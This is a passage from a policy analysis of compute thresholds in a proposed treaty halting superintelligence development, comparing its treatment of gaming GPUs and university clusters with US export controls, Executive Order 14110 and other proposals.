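The exemption for small amounts is in Article V, which covers chips that people already have, and Article VI has no such exemption for new chips. It requires officials to track all newly made AI chips from the factory "until they are installed in declared CCCs", the draft's abbreviation for covered chip clusters. If gaming cards are AI chips, a family could keep its gaming PC but could not replace a failed card with a new one.

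Article VI is a little more lenient elsewhere, in that sales of AI chips within and between member countries would be presumed approved. That would make little sense for shops if every chip had to end up in a declared facility, though the drafters may have been thinking only of data-centre hardware. But the article also halts production wherever tracking is not feasible, and it lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth in "approved applications". The article leaves open whether these include games.

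The research rules in Article VIII could also affect gaming cards. They restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so if a gaming card counts as an AI chip, Nvidia's engineers would need permission to work on its successor. Gamers might then get nothing newer than the cards of 2025 for as long as the halt lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

If the annex left gaming cards outside the definition of AI chips, the RTX 5090 would still be an advanced computer chip, a category that covers anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Member countries could trade it among themselves without restriction, and only exports to countries outside the treaty would need authorisation. Nobody has written the definition that would determine whether gaming cards could be sold normally or not at all.

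Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might recognise an AI chip by markers such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, an expensive kind of memory stacked close to the processor, and specialised components for multiplying matrices. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 680 of these components, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, but it uses GDDR7, the ordinary memory of graphics cards, instead of high-bandwidth memory.

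Memory type is the more practical test of the two, because two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory and inspectors could track it from their factories. But a test based on memory type alone would be easy to evade. Nvidia already sells a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, that combines the RTX 5090's graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7, three times as much memory as the gaming card has. Fourteen of these would exceed the draft's memory limit without using any high-bandwidth memory. An annex would work better if it also capped speed and memory, for instance at the level of the RTX 5090, and excluded cards with fast links such as NVLink from the exemption. Makers could then keep selling today's gaming cards, while faster cards or cards with more memory would need a decision from the treaty's technical body.

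### The case for leaving consumer cards alone

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a more relaxed conclusion. They study a different scheme, in which a security processor built into each data-centre AI chip would prove to other countries what the chip is doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. This scheme also has trouble separating gaming cards from AI chips, since the best gaming cards could meet any performance test for an AI chip. They consider three policies: exempting consumer cards, registering and overseeing them, or banning the sale of powerful ones to consumers. They expect that an exemption alone would be enough, provided that governments make reasonable efforts to keep the cards unsuitable for large-scale computing and to prevent stockpiling.

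Part of their case is that major companies avoid gaming cards for a mixture of legal and practical reasons, even though the cards are arguably better value than data-centre chips. The cards' slow links and small memory are obvious practical reasons. The legal reasons include Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software, which has barred most use in data centres since 2017. A treaty shouldn't rely on that licence, because Nvidia wrote it for commercial reasons and can drop it, and a government running a secret project would ignore it.

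Aarne and Petrie put more weight on detection. They think intelligence agencies and inspectors would soon notice a state or large company using consumer cards on a large scale. They also doubt that enough cards exist for a serious stockpile, and point out that a buyer becomes more conspicuous as its share of the market grows. If governments wanted more assurance, they could ask distributors at random to document that a sample of their cards had gone to ordinary customers.

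This works well against someone trying to match a leading AI company. Equalling a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about 236,000 RTX 5090s, which nobody could buy unnoticed. It is less effective against breaches of the much lower limits in the MIRI draft. On the draft's assumptions, about 920 RTX 5090s could perform a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in a month. They would cost about $6 million at November 2026 prices, and they are a tiny fraction of the cards in people's homes. The slow links would lengthen the run, perhaps considerably, but a patient group with that much money could buy the cards from many shops over a year. Random checks on distributors therefore seem more necessary under MIRI's treaty than in Aarne and Petrie's scheme.

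For now, a shortage makes bulk buying harder. Graphics cards became 35 per cent more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). In October, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia said it was still making the card. The article attributed the tight supply to high demand and to the share of production going to AI data centres. But a treaty that froze AI development would probably shrink that demand and free factory capacity for gaming cards, so negotiators would be taking a risk if they relied on the shortage.

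The argument about recalls bears most directly on surrender. If small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous, governments might want to fit the most powerful consumer cards with the same security processors, or restrict their sale. Aarne and Petrie answer that the cards already in circulation would be impractical to recall, so people with bad intentions could use those. New restrictions would impose administrative costs and deprive ordinary buyers of useful hardware while barely hindering the people they were aimed at. Police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, would have to deal with the threat either way.

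That seems right for the first few years, but less so as cards fail and their owners replace them. After ten years without new sales, fewer cards would still work and many of those would be old, whereas after ten years of unrestricted sales, homes would be full of cards several times as fast. Since a halt may last for decades, sales matter even in its first year. This favours a ceiling on the capacity of new cards over a complete exemption or a complete ban. A ceiling at today's level would take nothing away from current players.

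Registration is a middle option. Shops could record the buyers of new cards at modest cost, but a register would miss cards already sold unless their owners came forward, and checking it would require officials to enter private homes. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie suggest a gentler approach, a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking. This could encourage makers to sell locked-down devices, similar to game consoles, which already make it difficult to run arbitrary software. Most players would lose little, but people who use their cards for 3D graphics, scientific computing or their own programming would pay more and might reasonably object.

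A deeper problem is that the argument assumes the leaders keep advancing, and a treaty like MIRI's would stop them. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most advanced models of the day, and they accept that what small actors can do will keep growing. They expect that those with the most computing power will always be ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. Under such a treaty, if algorithms continue to improve in secret, people with exempt hardware catch up with the halted frontier, and nobody is further ahead to protect against them. The exemption is therefore safer in the scheme Aarne and Petrie designed it for than in a freeze, unless the freeze also stops research into better algorithms.

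### Open-weight models on home machines

Aarne and Petrie also assume that people with small amounts of hardware will not get hold of powerful models, because the security processors would protect the parameters. The processors cannot protect the parameters of open-weight models, which developers have already published for anyone to download. A critic of the exemption could say that a gaming PC should count as serious AI hardware if it can run one of these models.

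The size of the AI model a home computer can run depends mainly on the computer's memory. Users commonly compress models to about four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. At that size, the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090 can hold at most 64 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer when running the model, which also needs working space. OpenAI built gpt-oss-20B, the smaller of its two open models of 2025, to run in 16 gigabytes, the amount in an RTX 5080. The larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fits in 80 gigabytes, so three RTX 5090s or a desktop with 128 gigabytes of shared memory can hold it.

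A desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory can run much larger models. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, which occupy about 336 gigabytes at four bits each. It uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word it produces, so even a fairly slow machine can answer at reading speed. Scher and colleagues cite this model as an example of training close to the state of the art in August 2025. A private person in late 2026 can therefore run a model near the 2025 frontier on a single desktop. Newer models of the same size will generally be better, because developers get more out of a given amount of training each year. The draft's full memory allowance of 1,280 gigabytes would hold about 2.5 trillion parameters.

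A defender of the exemption can reply that none of this breaks the draft treaty, which limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations but does not limit their use. A single RTX 5090 would need more than seven years to reach that limit. Better prompts and software that lets a model act as an agent do not change its parameters, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes such techniques.

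The reply holds only if the models are safe to use. A small amount of further training, which one gaming card can easily do, can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could still use consumer cards to run and adjust models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that merely running existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They add that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would have to control use as well, with more invasive measures. Their judgement of existing models is now sixteen months old, and negotiators would have to reassess whatever models were public when the treaty began.

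Ending the exemption for gaming cards would still be a poor remedy. The model files would remain on disks around the world, and an ordinary processor with enough memory can run the same models, only more slowly. To prevent home use, a government would have to collect large-memory computers of every kind, including those not considered AI hardware. It could achieve more by acting before developers publish model parameters, because every strong model published before the treaty starts will stay usable on exempt machines, even if the annex allows few gaming cards.

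## Rules and proposals that cover only data-centre chips or very large clusters

The draft treaty still lacks an annex to separate gaming cards from AI chips, but US export rules have made that distinction since 2023. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls which chips companies may send to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Its rules cover shipments and let existing owners keep their hardware, but they still offer the best available record of what happens when a government restricts AI chips and exempts gaming cards by type.

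### How the export rules exempt gaming cards

The first controls, from October 2022, covered only fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Gaming cards were not covered because their links are slow. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its data-centre chips with slower links. In 2023 BIS dropped the link test because, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains, some chips outside the original controls were nearly as good for training AI models as those covered. Without the link test, the new limits would have covered a growing number of gaming cards, so BIS wrote an exemption.

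The 2023 rule uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if the chip's TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. BIS normally refuses these licences. For some weaker data-centre chips, the exporter only has to notify BIS in advance. The density test stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining many smaller chips.

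The rule is more lenient towards chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres. Below 4,800 TPP, they are outside these controls, whatever their density. At 4,800 or above, they are controlled but qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter needs a written purchase order, must notify BIS before the first shipment to China, and then waits 25 days while several agencies review the notice. BIS can refuse, so the notice works much like a licence application. The exception excludes military users and uses.

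A company could therefore buy any number of gaming cards below 4,800 TPP, the workaround that BIS closed for data-centre chips. One separate control limits this by requiring exporters to get a licence for any item subject to US rules if they know it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer partly by its 32-bit speed, with a threshold of 200,000 trillion operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the size of a small warehouse.

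The US export rules consider the market a chip is intended for as well as its performance. Nvidia's L40, a data-centre card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card in 2023. The L40 has a TPP of about 2,900, a little over half the RTX 4090's. An exporter must notify BIS before sending an L40 to China, but not before sending a gaming card with the same TPP. An inspector could not explain this difference from the circuit boards alone, because it depends on how the maker markets each card.

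In its 2023 rule, BIS also warns chip factories to look more closely at an order if the product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 4090 has about 76 billion transistors but uses ordinary graphics memory, so it would not trigger the warning. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar memory test for treaty inspectors, but BIS uses its test only to prompt questions and relies on the performance limits to decide whether a chip is controlled.

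### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese version

The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, just after the first controls, and Nvidia could sell it freely in China for a year. It performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second without the sparsity shortcut, for a TPP of about 5,285. The 2023 limit of 4,800 was about 9 per cent lower. The card still formally qualified for the notification exception, but Nvidia stopped selling it in China and designed a replacement.

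The replacement was the RTX 4090 D, which has 456 matrix-multiplication units, compared with 512 in the original. Its TPP is about 4,700, which is 2 per cent below the limit, and it has the same 24 gigabytes of memory as the original. The export rules did not restrict its sale in China (PC Gamer, *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*). Shortly before the launch, the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had threatened to control any chip that a company redesigned around a limit to enable AI work. However, BIS took no action against the 4090 D, and under its own rule it had no reason to, because the card was for gamers and below the limit.

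The restriction made little difference for AI work, because nine of the Chinese cards, the RTX 4090 D, have slightly more computing capacity than eight of the originals. The 4090 D's density is about 7.7, well above 5.92, so if Nvidia had marketed the same card for data centres, exporters would have needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. The draft treaty's 16-H100 limit applies almost equally to the two cards, since it would take 48 RTX 4090s or 54 RTX 4090 Ds to exceed it.

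Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090 D, launched for China in January 2025, has a TPP of about 4,750. Makers will evidently design up to any line a government publishes, and negotiators should expect this when they draft a treaty annex. It does little harm if the line is set where the danger begins, but a line set with a comfortable margin will lose most of it within one product cycle.

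### Whether exempt cards reached AI servers

Some gaming cards have ended up in AI servers. From November 2023, technology news sites reported that workshops in China were taking RTX 4090s apart and refitting them for server racks. Later reports described resellers fitting cards with more memory than Nvidia supplied. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

Most of these reports concern the RTX 4090, which BIS had already restricted, so the workshops must have used older stock or cards that came in by other routes. The reports contain much less information about exempt cards such as the 4090 D. But a buyer willing to rebuild a restricted gaming card would presumably also accept a slightly slower one that is legal and easy to buy. The rules also made resale simple, because an exporter had to notify BIS when a controlled gaming card entered China, but the 2023 rule required no notice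 for transfers within the country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) then created a separate exception for transactions that need no notice.

Leading Chinese developers appear to have depended far more on data-centre chips than on gaming cards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 link test. Gaming cards probably helped smaller companies, universities and people who wanted to run finished models. That partly supports Aarne and Petrie, who expect large companies to avoid gaming cards and outsiders to notice if they don't. Reporters did notice the workshops within weeks of the new rule, but the trade continued.

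The American record therefore suggests that exempting gaming cards is fairly safe in a contest over leading models, which need tens of thousands of well-connected chips. It is less reassuring for a treaty that bans training runs of 10^24 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions, about 1,300 of the 4090 D cards could complete such a run in a month, but the export rules would not count a cluster of these cards as a supercomputer until it had about 2,700.

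### What changed in 2026

In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began to consider applications case by case. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It was mainly for Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half the amount that American customers have received. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that China could buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s under this limit.

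The RTX 5090's TPP is less than a third of the new ceiling, and an exporter can now apply to send China a data-centre chip more than twice as fast as that card. Strict treatment of gaming cards would therefore achieve little, since a Chinese company with a licence for H200s has no use for a rack of rebuilt graphics cards. CNAS also considers the safeguards on these licences almost entirely unenforceable, because chips can change hands inside China and people can use them remotely.

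Other changes concern who uses the chips. Guidance from 31 May 2026 confirmed that licence requirements apply to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import H100s could still rent them in a foreign data centre. BIS had taken the view since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

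BIS's interim rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The embargoed group contains more than 20 countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the term, but it is unrelated to a halt to superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

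Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, the capacity of about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work as a unified whole count together. A Chinese company could rent just under that amount from one data centre without triggering the control. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, the company could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

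The November rule also has an exemption based on use, which lets a data centre provide any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on the data centre knowing what its customers are running.

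According to Morrison Foerster, the new data-centre control covers the classes of advanced chips that BIS defined in 2023, apart from high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The 2023 wording of those classes includes the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards but not their versions for China. A data centre using only RTX 5090s would reach the threshold at about 1,790 cards. The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

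BIS has made it harder for a chip designer to claim that a product is not for data centres. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips belong to the most restricted data-centre class unless the designer has official approval or someone can rebut the presumption. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it, depending on where the designer is based. A treaty could adopt the same presumption so that inspectors would not have to prove what a maker intended.

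BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a plan for worldwide licensing from the last days of the Biden administration, included an exception for small orders. In most countries outside the embargoed group, one customer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS never enforced the plan and has now formally rescinded it, which appears to have removed the exception too. The only remaining threshold is the November one for rented computing power, which does not apply to physical shipments. A university in Malaysia that orders a single server of eight H100s therefore comes under the new licence requirement, although the server is half the size that the draft treaty would let it keep.

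### Executive Order 14110 and the largest clusters

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which dealt with AI safety across the federal government. Its threshold for clusters was thousands of times higher than the draft treaty's. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. Owners did not need permission and could use the machines freely.

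The order set provisional criteria until the department wrote its own. The machines had to be in a single data centre, be connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach that maximum. But the order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision. At 8 bits, about 51,000 H100s are enough, or about 25,000 if the maximum includes the sparsity shortcut.

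This ambiguity became important in September 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had put a cluster of 100,000 H100s into operation. It was the largest AI cluster then known, yet it was 1 per cent below the reporting threshold by the 16-bit calculation and almost twice the threshold by the 8-bit one. The draft treaty avoids the problem by using TPP.

The threshold excluded almost everyone. Gaming PCs, university clusters and start-ups with a few hundred chips were far below it, and most commercial data centres in 2023 were also below it. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports and a higher network-speed threshold of 300 gigabits a second. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

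The order also left out some very large owners. A company with ten separate data centres of 40,000 H100s each would have had 400,000 chips but no cluster to report, even if the chips' performance was measured at 8-bit precision. The draft treaty would cover all ten data centres, since each is 2,500 times the treaty's threshold.

The order narrowed this gap by also requiring companies to report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever hardware they used. A cluster exactly at the hardware threshold could perform that many operations in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, so the two thresholds identified roughly the same companies. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order lowered the training threshold to 10^23 operations, because a smaller model might still help someone design a pathogen, but it left the hardware threshold unchanged.

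President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had completed its permanent rule. The cluster threshold had existed for less than 15 months, which was too short to show whether owners would divide their data centres to stay under it. They would have had little reason to, since these companies liked to announce the size of their clusters.

### The case for exempting small-scale computing on principle

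The export rules and the executive order excluded most people's hardware because it did not matter to their purpose. Sastry and colleagues also see excluding small-scale and non-AI computing as a safeguard against the governments that would run the controls.

To control computing power, a government might keep registers of chips, require reports on how people use them or acquire the technical means to switch them off. Each of these powers could also serve other purposes. A register that helps officials find a secret training run can also help them find dissidents' computers, and usage records can expose a company's plans or a private person's interests. If the law covers only industrial-scale data centres, it gives officials no authority over the computers most people use to write, play and talk to each other. A later government with worse intentions would have to extend the law in public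 before it could use these powers against those people.

An exemption protects owners better than a promise of restraint because it keeps officials from collecting their data at all. Confidentiality rules apply after the data has been collected, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are following them. Sastry and colleagues also want privacy-preserving verification methods and legal checks on regulators, but those have to work every day, whereas an exemption protects owners even when an agency is careless.

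Lower thresholds weaken this protection, including for people who rent computers. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) report on specialists' discussions about remote access to chips. Several specialists noted that if someone could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower than the job size that concerns officials. Cloud companies would then have to compare customers' timing, payments and identities across accounts. The burden would fall mainly on lawful users such as academic researchers and start-ups, because they are most of the customers at that scale.

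A tenfold reduction would lower the November rule's threshold from 758 H100s to about 76, which is still almost five times the draft treaty's limit but low enough to affect many research groups. Other specialists in the same discussions thought that well-chosen thresholds could stay narrow, because ordinary research uses far less computing power than training a leading model. That argument is reasonable if the rule targets leading models, but the gap between ordinary research and forbidden work is much smaller if it targets runs of 10^24 FLOP.

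The weakness of the safeguard Sastry and colleagues describe is that it sets no numerical threshold. They want governments to periodically review which hardware to control, because chips and algorithms change. A review could raise the threshold as easily as lower it, but a government that wanted to control small owners' hardware could cite new algorithms as a reason to lower it. A treaty could strengthen the safeguard by setting a minimum threshold that officials could not go below without a formal amendment. The MIRI draft has no such minimum and includes an emergency power to change the limit.

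For individuals, a threshold of 16 H100s still satisfies most of what Sastry and colleagues ask for, provided the annex deals sensibly with gaming cards. It doesn't satisfy their demand that controls stay with industrial-scale computing, because it would also cover three servers in a university basement.

### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, agrees with MIRI that governments should prevent superintelligence, but he would let AI development go much further first. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes blocking systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but letting companies keep building powerful tools that lack at least one of these. He would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and the running of any AI system at more than 10^20 FLOP a second.

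The training cap is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's Strict Threshold. The speed cap corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, the same as the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Biden's order required the owner of such a cluster to report it, while Aguirre would forbid the owner to use all of it to run one system.

His plan also sets lower thresholds with milder requirements. Companies would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Makers of specialised AI hardware would build in controls. Chips in a cluster with fast connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP a second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep working. The owner would keep physical possession, since the supervision would be in the chips and their software. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this if a state wants to cheat.

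Aguirre's line at 1,000 H100s and MIRI's at 16 each have to fit a different training cap. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, a cluster just below Aguirre's line would take about 32 years to reach his cap of 10^27 FLOP, while 16 H100s would take two years to reach MIRI's. Aguirre's line therefore leaves the wider margin. His cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, which accounts for the whole difference between the two lines, so anyone who thinks his cap is safe can let every university keep its cluster.

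### The lines side by side

The table converts each threshold to H100 equivalents at 16-bit precision. The November rule and the 2023 export controls are law, Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, and the other entries are proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Unit | Line | What is exempt | Duty above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, October 2023 | One chip not designed or marketed for data centres | 4,800 TPP (0.3 H100) | Any number of slower gaming cards, unless for a supercomputer | Notice to BIS, which may refuse, before shipment to China |
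| US interim rule, November 2026 | Computing power that a data centre or linked group provides to companies from embargoed countries | 12,000,000 TPP (758 H100s) | Smaller amounts and commercial recommender systems | Licence |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | One data centre's cluster with links above 100 gigabits a second | 10^20 operations a second (101,000 H100s, or 51,000 at 8-bit precision) | Smaller, scattered or slowly connected machines | Report |
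| Sastry and colleagues | Industrial-scale AI computing | No number | Small-scale and non-AI computing | Depends on the policy |
| Aguirre | Cluster of specialised AI chips with fast links | 10^18 FLOP a second (1,000 H100s) | Smaller clusters | Regular remote permission |
| MIRI draft treaty | AI chips in one place or working together | 253,184 TPP or 1,280 gigabytes of memory (16 H100s) | Smaller sets | Surrender to a declared facility |

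The export rule has the lowest number in the table, but it applies to each chip, not to the total. An exporter could send 10,000 RTX 4090 Ds, with the combined capacity of almost 3,000 H100s, to a thousand Chinese shops without notifying BIS. Under the draft treaty, a single owner could not keep 54 of them in a room. The treaty is less strict than the export rule about a single very fast chip, since someone could keep one several times faster than an H100 at home.

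### Why a reporting rule can set a higher line than a lasting ban

Executive Order 14110 required only reports, which take an owner a few hours, yet it left out almost everyone. The draft treaty would make much smaller owners surrender their machines. Judged by burden alone, the thresholds should be reversed, since a government could reasonably demand reports from small owners and surrender only from large ones. The thresholds differ because missing a cluster would undermine each rule to a different degree.

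Biden's order was meant to tell the government what the leading developers were doing. If the government had missed a cluster of 20,000 H100s, it would still have known about the larger clusters that produced the strongest models. Export controls have a similarly relative aim, which is to keep America ahead of China. CNAS points out that the American lead will widen if American computing power keeps growing about threefold a year while sales to China stay fixed. Rules with relative aims can exempt a good deal of hardware because the leaders' computing power keeps growing further beyond it.

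A halt removes that protection, because the leaders stop. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, about 1,250 H100s could do after four years what 101,000 could do at the start. After ten years, two would be enough. A threshold like the executive order's would therefore be useless in a treaty meant to last for decades. Without an effective research ban, even a threshold of 16 H100s would eventually fail.

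A violator could also make up for having few chips by running them for many years. Sixteen H100s running without interruption for twenty years would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's Strict Threshold, even if algorithms did not improve. Regulators writing a temporary reporting rule do not have to consider what an exempt owner might achieve over that long a period.

Mistakes are also easier to correct under a reporting rule. If BIS had discovered worrying work on clusters of 30,000 H100s, the government could have lowered the threshold and asked for more reports the following quarter. MIRI expects no such chance to correct a mistake under a ban on superintelligence. Someone who trusts defences more than MIRI does can accept a higher threshold for a ban as well.

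Finally, a ban gives people a stronger motive to hide than a reporting rule does. A company loses little by reporting a cluster it has already publicised, but a group determined to train a forbidden model would split its hardware, misdescribe it or buy whatever type the rule exempts. Negotiators therefore need to set the limit some margin below the smallest dangerous cluster. The tenfold reduction that Tang and Tran report was for rented computers, whose owners can at least see how much each customer uses.

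The draft treaty could have two thresholds, keeping surrender at 16 H100s and asking owners of somewhat smaller clusters only to report them. Officials would then have a list to work from if they later had to lower the surrender limit. Owners might object that a register is the first step towards collection, and the emergency power to change the limit overnight gives them some reason to think so. They would be more likely to register if the treaty guaranteed them time to appeal and compensation before anyone could take a reported machine.

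## University and small-company clusters

Under the MIRI draft, whether a laboratory could keep its AI chips would depend on the chips' speed and memory, and on what else was in the same building. The outcome would often have little to do with how much the laboratory could contribute to superintelligence.

### Which servers a laboratory could keep

An owner may keep two eight-chip H100 servers but not three. NVIDIA says the A100, the data-centre chip that came before the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Three eight-chip A100 servers have less than half the permitted computing capacity, but with 80 gigabytes on each chip they hold 1,920 gigabytes, one and a half times the memory limit.

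| Equipment | Capacity in H100-equivalents (limit 16) | Memory in gigabytes (limit 1,280) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 | No |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 | Yes |
| Three eight-chip A100 servers, 40 GB chips | 7.6 | 960 | No |
| Three eight-chip A100 servers, 80 GB chips | 7.6 | 1,920 | Yes, by memory alone |
| Six eight-chip V100 servers, 32 GB chips | 6.1 | 1,536 | Yes, by memory alone |
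| One eight-chip B200 server | 18.2 | about 1,400 | Yes |
| One eight-chip Rubin server | 32 or 71 | about 2,300 | Yes |

The draft would collect the 24 A100s but exempt the pair of H100 servers, which is faster. At half their maximum 16-bit speed, the A100s would need about eight and a half years to reach the Strict Threshold, while the H100 servers would need two years on the draft's assumptions. Memory matters to the limit's purpose of preventing training spread over many small sites, but the limit falls heavily on old academic equipment. The V100, a chip from 2017, runs at up to about 130 trillion operations a second and has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA. Forty-one of the 32-gigabyte version exceed the memory limit but have the computing capacity of only about five H100s.

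A start-up that buys a single current server, such as NVIDIA's eight-chip B200 server, immediately has a covered cluster. NVIDIA lists that server at 36,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with the sparsity shortcut, which is 18,000 trillion without it. Seven of the eight chips would be just within both limits.

The two figures for the newer Rubin server come from a flaw in how the draft defines an H100-equivalent. The draft gives both a 16-bit speed and a total processing performance (TPP), which agree for an H100. Rubin chips are much faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit precision, so the server equals 32 H100s by 16-bit speed and 71 by TPP. Even two Rubin chips would be exempt by 16-bit speed but covered by 8-bit TPP, so the annex would have to specify which measure applies.

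### How much computing university groups have

A typical academic experiment would be small enough to be exempt. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better equipped could use eight to 16. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Experiments on five to 16 GPUs became more common, but those on more than 32 stayed rare. Many papers did not report their hardware, so the true distribution is uncertain.

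However, the draft's memory limit applies to the whole machine, not to each experiment, and most academics run their experiments on shared machines. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025) lists the GPUs in the central clusters of nine institutions in October 2024, from 38 at the University of Western Australia to 490 at Monash. Eight of the nine exceed the limit even if every chip has the least memory available for its model, provided that each institution's chips are housed together or share a fast network. Those eight hold 2,181 of the 2,219 GPUs listed, or 98 per cent.

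The University of Sydney had 108 V100s, with a combined computing capacity of about 14 H100s, so it would be covered only because of their memory. Western Australia's mix of old and newer chips might or might not be covered.

This estimate leaves out servers and workstations that belong to individual groups. The share of all university chips would be lower, and the share of separate groups lower still. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, describes researchers who test ideas on a personal workstation with one 48-gigabyte GPU and then move to a handful of shared A100 servers. But 27 such workstations in one building exceed the memory limit even without the servers.

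Individual campus machines range from slightly over the line to far beyond it:

- The University of Graz's cluster for the humanities includes 12 H200s with 141 gigabytes each. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities*, describe its use for handwriting recognition and language models. The H200s alone hold 1,692 gigabytes. A partner university in Krems has six more, which would be exempt by themselves, but the draft would count them with the Graz chips if the two sites ran jobs together.
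- The University of South Carolina's Hyperion cluster has 36 A100s and four H100s in one expansion alone, according to *Hyperion* (2026). That expansion has about 15 H100-equivalents of capacity but at least 1,760 gigabytes of memory.
- Paderborn University's Otus has 108 H100s with 94 gigabytes each, as *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) reports, nearly seven times the capacity limit.
- The University of Texas at Austin has more than 5,000 GPUs, over 4,000 of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. If those match the chips in a B200 server, they equal about 9,100 H100s.

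The Texas cluster is close to the size at which the draft would normally let a data centre stay where it is. The other three would have to move, even though they have far less computing power.

### One laboratory from registration to remote use

Suppose a medical-imaging group owns the three A100 servers in the table, with 80 gigabytes on each chip. It reports them to its government, which enters them in the treaty register. Giving one server to another department would bring the group down to exactly 1,280 gigabytes, but the draft forbids breaking up a covered cluster to escape the rule, so the group must surrender all three.

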